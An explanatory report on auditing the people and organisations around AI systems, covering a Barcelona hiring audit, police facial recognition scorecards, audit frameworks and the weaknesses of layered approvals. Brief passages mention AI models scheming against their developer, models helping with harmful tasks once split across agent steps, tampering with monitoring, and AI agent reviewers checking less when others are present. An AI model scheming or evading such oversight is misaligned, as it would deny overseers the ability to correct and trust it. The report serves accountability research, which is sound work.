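# Auditing the people and organisations around AI systems: incentives, approval chains and barriers to intervention

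## What does an audit of people and organisations examine?

A sociotechnical audit is a structured examination of an AI system and the people, rules and organisation around it, against stated criteria. Employment agencies, welfare offices, courts, hospitals and police forces use AI systems to help make decisions about people. Much of the testing of these systems covers only the software, measuring how often it errs and whether it errs more for some groups than for others. A sociotechnical auditor also asks who approved the system, what staff gain or lose by relying on it, and what happens to someone who tries to correct it or switch it off.

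Those questions apply to two kinds of organisation. A developer builds an AI system or model, and a deployer uses one in its own work. A single company can be both. But a deployer that buys the product from someone else may know little about how the software helped to produce the decisions for which the deployer is responsible.

### What makes something an audit

The general definition of an audit comes from quality management. *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), follows the wording of the international standards and defines it as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. Auditors must not be responsible for what they audit.

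An audit has four parts: a claim, a criterion, evidence and a finding. Suppose a welfare agency claims that a caseworker reviews every fraud alert before the agency stops anyone's payments. The auditor judges that claim against a criterion. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), allows a wide choice of criteria, including laws, published standards and the organisation's own policies. Here the criterion could be an agency policy that requires caseworkers to read the claimant's reply. The evidence might be computer logs showing that caseworkers closed a third of the files without ever opening that reply. The auditor needs both the policy and the logs to find that practice falls short of the policy.

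People use the word "audit" loosely for several related activities that catch different things. In a model evaluation, testers feed the software chosen inputs and measure the outputs. The results can serve as evidence in an audit, but they don't show who reads the outputs or what those readers do next. Impact assessments follow a pattern that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces to environmental assessment. The organisation describes the system, its purpose and its likely effects before deployment, so the assessment is mostly a record of intentions. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment.

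An incident inquiry starts with harm that has already happened and works back to the causes. The best-known example is the investigation of the 1986 Challenger explosion. A rubber seal failed in the cold, but some people at NASA and its contractors already knew of that risk, and the harder question was why the organisation flew anyway. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that close examination of disasters like Challenger usually shows that people knew the hazards beforehand and failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. If they are right, an auditor can look for such failures before an accident happens.

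### The social half of "sociotechnical"

The word "sociotechnical" came from research at a British coal mine. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf describe how, after the Second World War, a mine owner brought in large new cutting machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns cancelled out the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute observed and interviewed the miners. Under the old method, small, stable teams had each worked their own tunnel and been paid by weight, which gave them pride in the work and rival teams to compete against. The machines needed many workers at once and merged everyone's output into one anonymous total. The researchers concluded that the owner could restore efficiency only by treating the machinery and the miners' social order as a single system.

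Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) brought the idea to machine learning in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They named five "abstraction traps", mistakes designers make when they leave the social setting out of their model of a system. In the framing trap, designers model only part of the system in which fairness has to hold. In the portability trap, they move a tool to a new setting where it misleads or does harm. In the formalism trap, they treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness, although people also judge fairness by procedure and context, and continue to argue about it. In the ripple effect trap, they overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people already there. In the solutionism trap, they fail to consider that the best answer may not involve technology.

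Selbst and colleagues illustrate the framing trap with risk assessment tools used in bail decisions. A developer can promise that the racial gap in treatment will stay below some limit if a court follows the tool's risk thresholds, but judges can overrule the tool. Suppose it recommends release for 60% of defendants in each of two groups. If judges follow every recommendation to detain but overrule one release recommendation in ten for the first group and one in five for the second, the courts release 54% of the first group and 48% of the second. The developer's test, though accurate, misses this gap because it measures the tool's recommendations and not the judges' decisions.

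The break can also have a more ordinary cause than judicial bias. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) reviewed 22 long-running studies of such tools in care work. In one of them, clinicians rarely saw the medical histories that a system generated, because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver the reports, a problem that no accuracy score would show.

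People disagree about how much of the social side of a system an audit should cover, and the term "sociotechnical audit" also has a narrower sense. In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) use it for a study of an algorithm and its users together, in which the auditor varies what users see and measures how they respond. They tried this on targeted advertising with 244 paid volunteers and more than 500,000 advertisements. They recorded the advertisements each person's browser loaded for a week, then paired people at random and swapped their advertisements for another week. People responded better to the advertisements targeted at them throughout, but they also grew more receptive to their partner's within the week, which suggests that some of the effect of targeting comes from repetition.

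This clever design produced a result that testing the algorithm alone could not have, but it does not cover managers, budgets or sign-offs. Kroll and colleagues define an AI system much more broadly, to include review and approval processes, procurement, and the incentives of individuals and institutions. They argue that good scores on component tests are necessary but do not establish safety, since accidents happen even when every component works to specification. The discussion below uses this broader definition.

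### Approval chains, incentives and intervention barriers

Within that wide boundary, three things deserve most of an auditor's attention.

An approval chain is the sequence of people or committees who must consent before an organisation releases, changes, pauses or withdraws an AI system. An ethics panel reviewed the London Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition, but the force had no duty to act on the panel's recommendations, according to *A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022).

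Incentives are what people and organisations stand to gain or lose from a decision. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 aircraft, which later had a series of fatal accidents.

An intervention is any act by staff to correct, override, pause or stop an AI system, or to escalate a concern about it. An intervention barrier is a rule, cost, target or fear that makes staff less likely to intervene when they think they should. South Wales Police began using live facial recognition on the public in 2017 but, according to Radiya-Dixit, had no whistleblower policy until 2019.

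An auditor can examine the people and organisation around an AI system only if the organisation has written down who decides what. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), which covers whether AI systems hold up under difficult conditions, finds that a technically auditable system is not enough and that the organisation must also define responsibilities, decision authority and a procedure for handling disagreements.

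### Internal and external auditors

An internal audit unit sits inside the organisation, checks its controls and reports to the board, not to the managers it examines. An external auditor belongs to neither the developer nor the deployer. ISO's guidelines also recognise an intermediate type, the second-party audit, in which an organisation audits its own supplier, as a hospital would if it inspected the company that supplies its diagnostic software.

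*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that external audit "adds independence and loses access". Outsiders are freer to report bad news than insiders, whose careers it could harm, but they may never see the evidence in minutes and emails that insiders can read. Outsiders conducted both of the audits below, and their lack of access affected what they could conclude.

### A hiring pipeline in Barcelona

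Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches job seekers with vacancies through TalentClue, a commercial search platform. Galdón-Clavell (2026), of the auditing organisation Eticas, examined the whole arrangement in *Applied and Filtered*, published in August. Her data covered September 2017 to September 2022 and contained about 497,000 entries, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

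She divided the process into seven stages:

1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to a single analyst.
3. The analyst turns the employer's wishes into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst runs the search on TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns a filtered set of profiles.
6. The analyst picks a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews and hires.

Nobody recorded the keywords, the candidates the platform left out, or the analyst's reasons for choosing one person over another.

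Checked only at its two ends, the process looks fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell then looked inside, using the disparate impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the best-performing group. United States guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. (Neither EU nor Spanish law sets such a number.) If men make up the remainder, the end-to-end shares imply a ratio of roughly 0.93. At the shortlisting stage the figures are these:

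| Shortlisting rate | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

The reassuring measure is 0.93, while the worst of these is 0.758. The two ratios are not fully comparable, because one concerns hiring and the other shortlisting. The hiring figure is also based on limited records, since the agency does not systematically collect data on what happens after it hands over a shortlist.

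Other disparities were unrelated to selection rates. Women's profiles matched vacancies with minimum salaries that were on average €1,147 lower than those for men's profiles, and the gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, did not appear in the data. This could be because they were excluded or because someone trimmed the dataset. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor's conclusion would have depended on the year of the audit.

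Galdón-Clavell presents the contrast as evidence of what model-only audits miss, which is slightly more than her data support. Neither she nor the agency had access to TalentClue's matching logic, weights or internal fairness tests, so nobody tested the model on its own. A competent test of the platform alone might have found some of the same skew. She also had no data on candidates' qualifications or experience, and she acknowledges that she cannot separate the effects of the candidate pool, the software and the analysts. The audit does establish that a total can look fair even when there are large disparities within a process, and that Barcelona Activa had no means of noticing them. The second finding does not depend on statistics. Lack of access and organisational context is a common complaint, which Birhane and colleagues also recorded in their survey of 341 AI audits.

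### Police facial recognition in England and Wales

An earlier audit put the organisation's conduct directly into the criteria. Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, compiled legal and ethical standards for police use of facial recognition, drawing on existing literature and on feedback from academics, government, civil society and police organisations. They then applied the standards to three deployments, and all three failed. Radiya-Dixit's longer report of 2022 has the full scorecards, with 41 yes-or-no questions in four sections. One question asks whether there are clear limits on who can go on a watchlist. Another asks whether published evidence shows that officers' review of the software's matches is reliable, and another whether an ethics committee can veto the project. Adding up the scores gives this:

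| Criteria met | South Wales, live (2017–19) | Metropolitan Police, live (2016–19) | South Wales, mobile phone (2021–22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standards (19) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Technical reliability (5) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Human decision-making (8) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Expertise and oversight (9) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total (41) | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The choice of measure matters even within the technical questions. Police forces often quote the false positive rate, the share of all the people scanned whom the software wrongly matches. Radiya-Dixit gives the example of scanning a crowd of 10,000 and getting ten matches, seven of them wrong. The false positive rate is only 0.07%, but the precision, the share of matches that are right, is 30%. In the real trials, precision was 24% in South Wales and 19% in London. Officers were supposed to catch the errors, but even after their review, precision was only 69%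 in South Wales and 36% in London.

The mobile phone trial is the most instructive of the three because the software did well. It returned the match as its top result every time it was used, and South Wales Police had run a non-operational trial first. The deployment still met only 7 criteria. Its watchlist included all of the force's custody images, including images of unconvicted people, and the ethics committee that looked at the project was internal to the force and included police officers.

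Radiya-Dixit scored a question zero whenever the public could not find out the answer, gave no partial credit and weighted every question equally. The Metropolitan Police's score of 1 out of 41 therefore partly reflects secrecy and does not mean that the force broke 40 rules. She also supports a ban on police use of the technology in public spaces. The Court of Appeal ruled the first South Wales deployment unlawful, but this is not independent confirmation of her findings, because she based the legal questions partly on that ruling.

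She acknowledges a further limit, which is that police may describe one practice and follow another. Published documents were enough to show that the London panel had no veto, but not whether an officer who doubted a match felt free to let the person walk on.

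## Which audit frameworks cover organisations, and what do they check?

An audit framework sets out who audits, what they examine and what evidence they collect. Early frameworks for AI started with a single product and then covered the people around it, while several newer ones start with the company or agency itself. The starting point affects whether approval chains, incentives and barriers to intervention get examined, because an auditor whose brief covers only a product has little reason to ask for board minutes or bonus rules.

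### Audits that start from a product

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, described one of the first complete procedures for auditing an AI system from inside the company that builds it. Their paper, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, divides the work into five stages, each of which leaves documents behind:

1. In scoping, the auditors review what the product is for and assess its likely social impact.
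2. In mapping, they list the people who build the product or feel its effects, and interview staff about how it came to be made.
3. In artifact collection, they gather the engineers' own records. These include datasheets, which describe the training data, and model cards, which describe a model's performance and intended uses.
4. In testing, they try to make the system fail, then rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
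5. In reflection, they agree a plan with the engineers for fixing the problems, and write a summary report.

Auditors learn about the organisation mainly from interviews at the mapping stage, which can reveal who wanted the product and who had doubts. But the auditors are looking for risks in this one product, so a manager's habit of overruling the safety team matters to them only as a reason the product might fail.

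Language models have made it harder to define "the product", since one company may build a model and thousands of others may build on top of it. Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, therefore splits auditing into three layers. Governance auditors examine the company that builds and distributes the model, model auditors examine the model before release, and application auditors examine each product that uses it. Findings at each layer inform the others. For example, if a model auditor found that a model often gets drug doses wrong, an application auditor would know to test a hospital chatbot for the same mistake, and a governance auditor could ask why the company's release checks had missed it. Mökander, who also spent 12 months observing an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, concludes that such audits can help organisations find and reduce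 some ethical risks but have significant institutional and technical limits.

Few AI audits covered governance by the end of 2024. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) report searching six databases in November 2024 for audits that look beyond the model to how a system fits with other software and its surroundings. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58, of which 40 assess technical performance. Only four assess oversight, meaning whether somebody clearly holds decision-making authority and uses it, and only six give managers a significant part in the audit. The review leaves out ISO standards, so it probably undercounts work on how organisations manage AI. However, 38 of the 58 documents conceptualise or propose an audit rather than apply an existing method, so some of the few that assess oversight may also be only proposals.

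### Audits of companies that build AI

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, let outsiders test those models for dangerous abilities. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) see little evidence that anyone provides the same assurance about how the companies are run. They propose an internal audit unit like those in banks and listed companies, with work at three levels. At the model level, auditors check what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. At the system level, they check the controls around the model, such as access restrictions, activity logs and incident response. At the governance level, they check who makes decisions and how, including board oversight, escalation, override controls and release gates, where a model needs approval to proceed.

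Gomez and colleagues compare these levels on cost, friction (how much an audit delays releases) and how quickly audit findings go out of date. They rate model-level audits high on all three, system-level audits medium and governance-level audits low. A model-level audit needs scarce specialists and can delay a launch, and its findings may be obsolete as soon as someone discovers a new way round the safeguards. A governance-level audit relies mostly on interviews and documents, and its findings stay current for longer because decision rights change infrequently.

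These ratings are judgements, and the least certain is the claim that governance findings last. Gomez and colleagues themselves point out that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and that growth on this scale can create new teams and pull practice away from established procedure. The written rules may well stay the same for a year, but the pressure on the people who apply them can change in a week if a competitor releases something better.

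Cheap governance audits are also known to miss bad practice when the paperwork is good. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit reporting company Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but its staff had not patched known software flaws, and attackers got in through them. To catch this, auditors distinguish between design effectiveness (whether a control would work if people followed it) and operational effectiveness (whether it works in practice). Organisation charts, policies and written procedures show only what a company intends to do and how, so auditors need interviews, incident records and internal messages to see what people do when they are in a hurry. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Boeing, where auditors who looked at the actual work found systematic failures to follow written procedures.

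The most useful part of their proposal for anyone auditing an approval chain is a set of sample tests, which include these:

- Look for documented occasions when the company's safety framework stopped or materially changed a release.
- Read unredacted board and committee minutes to see whether any release went ahead over an unresolved safety concern or a dissenting view.
- Compare actual release decisions with the numerical risk limits the company set itself.
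- Check that the version of the model in use is the same one that passed the safety evaluation.

An auditor can run all of these tests with records a company should have, though the results need some interpretation. If a framework has stopped none of twenty releases, the gate may be a formality, or all twenty may have been fine. Minutes contain only the dissent that somebody voiced and somebody else wrote down, so a company where nobody dares to object would easily pass a check of its minutes.

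Auditors across industries usually review high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two to three years. Gomez and colleagues consider annual reviews adequate for governance and stable controls but too infrequent for models, because the computing power used to train them has been doubling about every six months. They would add repeat audits after serious incidents, automated checks on systems, and rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, such as a release without the required safety sign-off. They favour a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive inside the company calls on outside specialists.

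However, the only incentives inside a company that they discuss are the auditors' own. They want internal auditors to have no stake in a launch, but they don't propose testing whether the engineers, managers and safety staff have a stake in it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outsiders to do the auditing, and want them to draw conclusions about the company as a whole. Their reason is that an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the risk it poses, which they call an abstraction error. Suppose an auditor examines a company's public chatbot and gives it a clean report. They describe four ways in which such a report could be accurate and still mislead:

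- Portfolio blindness: the company also runs an internal system with much wider permissions than the chatbot, and nobody has audited it.
- Configuration drift: after the audit, an engineer relaxes a filter or connects the chatbot to a new tool. The model is the same but the risk has changed.
- Non-compositional safety: the model refuses harmful requests in a single chat, but helps with the same task as part of an agent that works through a long series of steps.
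- Boundary mismatch: the public interface is secure, but the storage for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is not. A thief could run the stolen weights without any of the safeguards.

All four errors concern which pieces of technology the auditor looked at, so an auditor could in principle avoid most of them by testing more technology. Later in the paper, Brundage and colleagues give a stronger argument for examining people. They write that an auditor has to know who is responsible for what, how the company produces its documents and what incentives the writers faced, because this helps show how far to trust everything else. For example, a safety report written to meet a launch date deserves more checking than the same report written without a deadline. They cite internal pressure that safety teams have faced to narrow their scope or sign off early.

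How much an auditor could find out depends on the depth of the audit, which is graded in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost estimates have "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length | Evidence about the organisation | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, written statements by the company, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
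| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Decision records, escalation logs, release checklists, past incidents, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any process or decision, internal messages about safety, an assessment of safety culture | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
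| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of yet | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They cite as an example METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models committing sabotage. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Gomez and colleagues, Anthropic supplied written responses, interviews and answers to a checklist, and METR identified where the evidence was strong and where it was limited.

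For approval chains, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and can't detect a gap between documents and practice, which was the problem at Equifax. An AAL-2 auditor reads decision records, asks staff in different departments how decisions are really made, and might conclude that the company followed its release gate for a particular launch. AAL-1, the proposed minimum for the industry, would therefore miss the most common kind of organisational failure, while AAL-2, which might catch it, costs roughly twice as much or more. An AAL-3 auditor would watch major decisions as the company made them, which is the sort of access that embedded evaluators aim for.

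Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This matters for auditing incentives because companies are likely to withhold pay and promotion records. But Brundage and colleagues don't list such records as evidence for any of the four levels. An AAL-3 auditor, who has authority to examine any process, could presumably demand them, but nothing in the levels would prompt the auditor to do so or help in assessing the records.

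### Frameworks for organisations that use AI

Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only deploy AI, and the internal audit proposal also concerns developers, so a school system or welfare agency needs a different framework. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) proposes one, Institutional Alignment Readiness, for public bodies, especially those short of money and staff. An assessor uses it before launch to judge whether a particular institution is ready for a particular system.

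It grew out of two projects in a large public education system. In one, software estimated young children's body measurements from photographs to identify those who might need a referral. The team collected data and built an early model within two months, then spent more than six months extending data collection to other schools because staff had to negotiate approval and access at each site. In the other, software analysed recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Internal reviewers required several safeguards before allowing a wider launch, including restrictions on who could see a child's risk score, protocols to avoid stigmatising labels and a formal referral pathway. Neither system had gone beyond a limited pilot when Legara and colleagues wrote, and the obstacles were mostly institutional.

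Legara and colleagues' framework has five dimensions: fit with the institution's procedures, data, human oversight, long-term funding and legal compliance. They want technical leads, compliance experts, frontline operators and an external reviewer to make the assessment as a team. The team decides whether the system is unready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot or ready for wider use, without giving it a score.

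Two of the indicators directly concern approval chains and intervention. The team checks for a documented approval pathway, with defined authority to say go, pilot only or no-go, and for clear authority to override the system. Legara and colleagues recognise that human review can exist in name only, and ask whether qualified reviewers are available in practice. But they treat approval mainly as something that can delay a promising system. An assessor would establish that a named official has the power to refuse, but wouldn't ask whether she has ever used it, or what consequences she would face for using it after the minister had announced the launch. No dimension covers incentives. Legara and colleagues acknowledge that two projects in one education system can't validate the framework, and want independent teams to test it elsewhere.

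US bank regulators issued guidance on some of these questions in 2011, written for statistical models used in lending and trading. The guidance, known as SR 11-7, centres on "effective challenge", which means critical review by people who can find a model's flaws and get them fixed. According to the regulators, this depends on the reviewer's incentives, competence and influence. Suppose a model predicts which borrowers will default. A reviewer whose bonus rises with the volume of lending has an incentive to overlook its flaws, and one who can't follow the statistics lacks the competence to find them. A junior analyst may have the right incentives and enough competence, but if the lending department can ignore her memo, she lacks the influence to get the flaws fixed.

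SR 11-7 also held that reviewers have stronger incentives to challenge a model when they are separate from its developers and when pay practices and corporate culture support such challenges.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge but changes the description of the reviewer, who now needs expertise, independence, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Competence and influence are largely unchanged, but independence has replaced incentives. The two are related, but a reviewer in a separate department can still depend for promotion on someone who wants the model approved. The guidance mentions incentives later, as an example of a conflict of interest between the groups that develop and validate models. It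 doesn't mention pay or culture.

Several other changes weaken the new guidance as a basis for auditing organisations:

- It is not enforceable. The regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.
- The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
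- A bank may use a model before anyone has validated it if there is, for example, an urgent business need. The regulators suggest extra precautions in such cases, including limits on the model's use. For an auditor of approval chains, a list of these exceptions would be an obvious thing to request.
- A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Older kinds of machine learning remain covered.

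The guidance therefore covers a bank's default-prediction model but not a language model that summarises the same borrowers' files for a loan officer. The regulators leave controls for such tools to each bank's own risk management. They planned to ask the industry for information about its use of generative and agentic AI. In July, a review by the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described that request as planned.

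There was a case for loosening the rules. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports complaints that SR 11-7 was being applied more prescriptively than its drafters intended, especially at small banks. A detailed framework can become a checklist, and more guidance on incentives would not necessarily have led anyone to examine those incentives.

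### What the general standards ask about responsibility and culture

Three widely used documents that apply to AI more generally cover responsibility better than culture, but they give little guidance on how an auditor should check either.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations document roles and lines of communication, make executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, and encourage critical thinking and a safety-first attitude among staff. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI, and organisations can be certified against it. It requires internal audits and requires senior management to assign responsibilities and authority. Its controls include a process for reporting concerns. Legara and colleagues argue that a NIST assessment would not have revealed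 the approval delays and missing referral pathways in their two projects.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is for developers, many of whom have signed it. As Gomez and colleagues explain, its eighth commitment requires a company to allocate responsibility for assessing how well it manages the most serious risks, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can choose who does the assessment. Under the same commitment, companies promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The examples of how to do this are more concrete than anything in the other two documents, and include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and anonymous surveys that ask whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns.

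### Where the methods run out

The table shows how far each framework goes. "Test" means the framework describes how an auditor could find out whether and how an arrangement works in practice. "Existence" means an auditor would establish only that a rule, role or channel exists.

| Framework | Who audits | Main evidence | Approval chains | Incentives | Intervention barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
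| Raji and colleagues | The developer's own auditors | Product documents, staff interviews, tests | Partly, through interviews | No | No |
| Mökander, three layers | Independent auditors | Differs by layer | Existence | No | No |
| Gomez and colleagues | Internal audit, with outside specialists | Policies, minutes, interviews, logs | Test | Only the auditors' own | Existence |
| Brundage and colleagues | External auditors | From company statements (AAL-1) to any record (AAL-3) | Test, from AAL-2 | Named | Partly, through interviews and escalation logs |
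| Legara and colleagues | Mixed team with an external reviewer | Review of the institution before launch | Existence | No | Existence, plus staffing |
| SR 26-2 | Bank's reviewers; internal audit checks their work | Model documents, validation results | Existence | Named | Reviewer's influence named |
| NIST framework | The organisation itself | Its own records | Existence | No | Culture named |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Internal auditors and certifiers | Management records | Existence | No | Existence |
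| EU Code of Practice | Whoever the developer chooses | Developer's choice; staff surveys suggested | Existence | Named | Surveys suggested |

The frameworks cover approval chains best, probably because each approval leaves a record of the date, the signature and the model version, and an auditor can check that these occur in the right order.

Barriers to intervention are harder to audit because the evidence is often something that didn't happen. Most of the frameworks check only whether somebody has the authority to intervene. A hospital could pass by naming a doctor in a policy, even if she has four minutes for each patient and must write a page of justification whenever she disagrees with the software. Davis and colleagues mention a study that goes further. Moreau, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) examined how social workers adjusted or kept their own risk scores relative to an algorithm's. That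 kind of comparison shows whether people use their authority, but not what stops them when they don't. The anonymous surveys in the EU Code might reveal the reasons, provided that staff believe the surveys are anonymous.

The frameworks mention incentives but give no method for testing them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to know the incentives of whoever wrote a document, SR 11-7 made a reviewer's incentives one of three conditions for effective challenge, and the EU Code lists incentives among its examples of a healthy culture. None of them specifies which records to collect or what findings would justify reporting a failure, so none supplies a criterion in the sense used in the earlier definition of an audit.

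The gap exists even though auditors can examine incentives. For a 2011 report on pay at large banks, the Federal Reserve examined whether each bank adjusted bonuses for the risks that an employee's work created for the bank. When the review began, no bank had a well-developed strategy for doing this, and many made no effective adjustment. As a good example, the report cited a few banks that deducted the cost of a possible cash shortage from the profits that determined bonuses. An auditor at an AI company could similarly check whether a bonus that depends on a launch date takes account of the risks that the employee's work creates.

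## How can an approval chain let a bad AI system through?

An auditor of an approval chain needs to know who has the power to release, change, pause or withdraw the system, what evidence that person must see first and who can overrule the decision. Different people often hold these powers. For example, a hospital committee might have to approve a new diagnostic tool, while the supplier could update the software overnight, and a ward manager who wanted to switch it off would have to write to the committee and wait.

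Even a careful safety document can fail to define who approves a system and how people can intervene. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The argument rested partly on the claim that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, so a model would need the same level of skill to get past it. Six outside reviewers then spent about four person-months examining the case. They found no definition of reviewer roles, approval authority, escalation paths, intervention times or shutdown arrangements, and could not tell whether the case had played any part in a decision to deploy the model (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from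 External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*).

The reviewers worked from published documents and had little contact with Google DeepMind, so it may well have unpublished rules. But the company's argument depends on oversight, and outsiders can't judge how good that oversight is without knowing who can refuse or stop what.

An organisation that has defined all these powers can still approve a bad system, or fail to stop one. Approvers may rely on each other to do the checking, or see only the evidence that favours release. Someone may bypass the approvers, or the rules may require approval to stop a system but not to keep it running.

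### Approvers who rely on each other

Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of the faults in a system. If three such reviewers work independently and any of them can block the release, a fault gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. If each reviewer reads less carefully because the other two are checking, and misses 60% of the faults, then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% get through, eight times as many.

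| Each reviewer catches | One reviewer misses | Two miss | Three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 55% | 45% | 20.3% | 9.1% |
| 40% | 60% | 36% | 21.6% |
| 33% | 67% | 44.9% | 30.1% |
| 25% | 75% | 56.3% | 42.2% |

Three reviewers do worse than one attentive reviewer if each has less than about a 33% chance of catching a problem. For two reviewers the threshold is about 45%, so their attention can slip less before they do worse than the single reviewer. Nobody would see this in the paperwork, because the release has the same number of signatures whether or not the reviewers read the file closely.

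Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, wrote the best-known account of this problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). The paper discusses plans to protect nuclear sites by adding more guards, and describes three ways backups can backfire. First, a single cause can defeat several backups at once, or an extra component can itself cause the failure, as when a new guard turns out to be a thief. Second, people may shirk when they know that others are on duty. Third, people who feel safer may take bigger risks. Something like this third effect occurred before the Challenger accident. The joint that failed had a second rubber seal as a backup, and managers' faith in it made them more willing to accept damage to the first seal.

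Sagan's argument rests on theory and past accidents, and doesn't measure how much people relax. Some measurements come from hospitals, many of which require a second nurse to check certain medicines. In *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, but the second nurse checked independently for only 36. For 3,296, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and for the other 231 the check was incomplete or didn't happen. Among the doses that required a double check, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors, although each check took more than six minutes on average.

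In this hospital, a two-person rule almost never produced two separate judgements. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works. Where double-checking was optional, nurses who chose to do it made fewer errors. Perhaps they asked for a second opinion when something looked wrong, or the more careful nurses asked more often.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018) reports more encouraging results. The trial tested nurses in a simulated emergency with two planted mistakes. Of the nurses who checked alone, 9% noticed a wrong dose and 54% noticed a wrong vial. With a double check, 33% caught the wrong dose and 100% caught the wrong vial. These rates are higher than the roughly 17% and 79% expected if two nurses checked independently and each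 did as well as a nurse checking alone. But there were only about twenty in each group, and people may be unusually alert in a simulation.

A second person may help less when the task is to check a computer's advice. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals on simulated flight tasks. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automated aid had failed to flag, and to follow the aid when other instruments contradicted it.

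None of these studies supports a particular figure such as 40%. Together, they suggest that a second check can be worth having if the second person forms a view before hearing the first person's. An auditor can look for evidence of this in the records.

### When the reviewers are AI agents

AI agents now do some of the checking, and they too can show diffusion of responsibility, in which each checks less because others are there to check. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same jobs, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. Each team had one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

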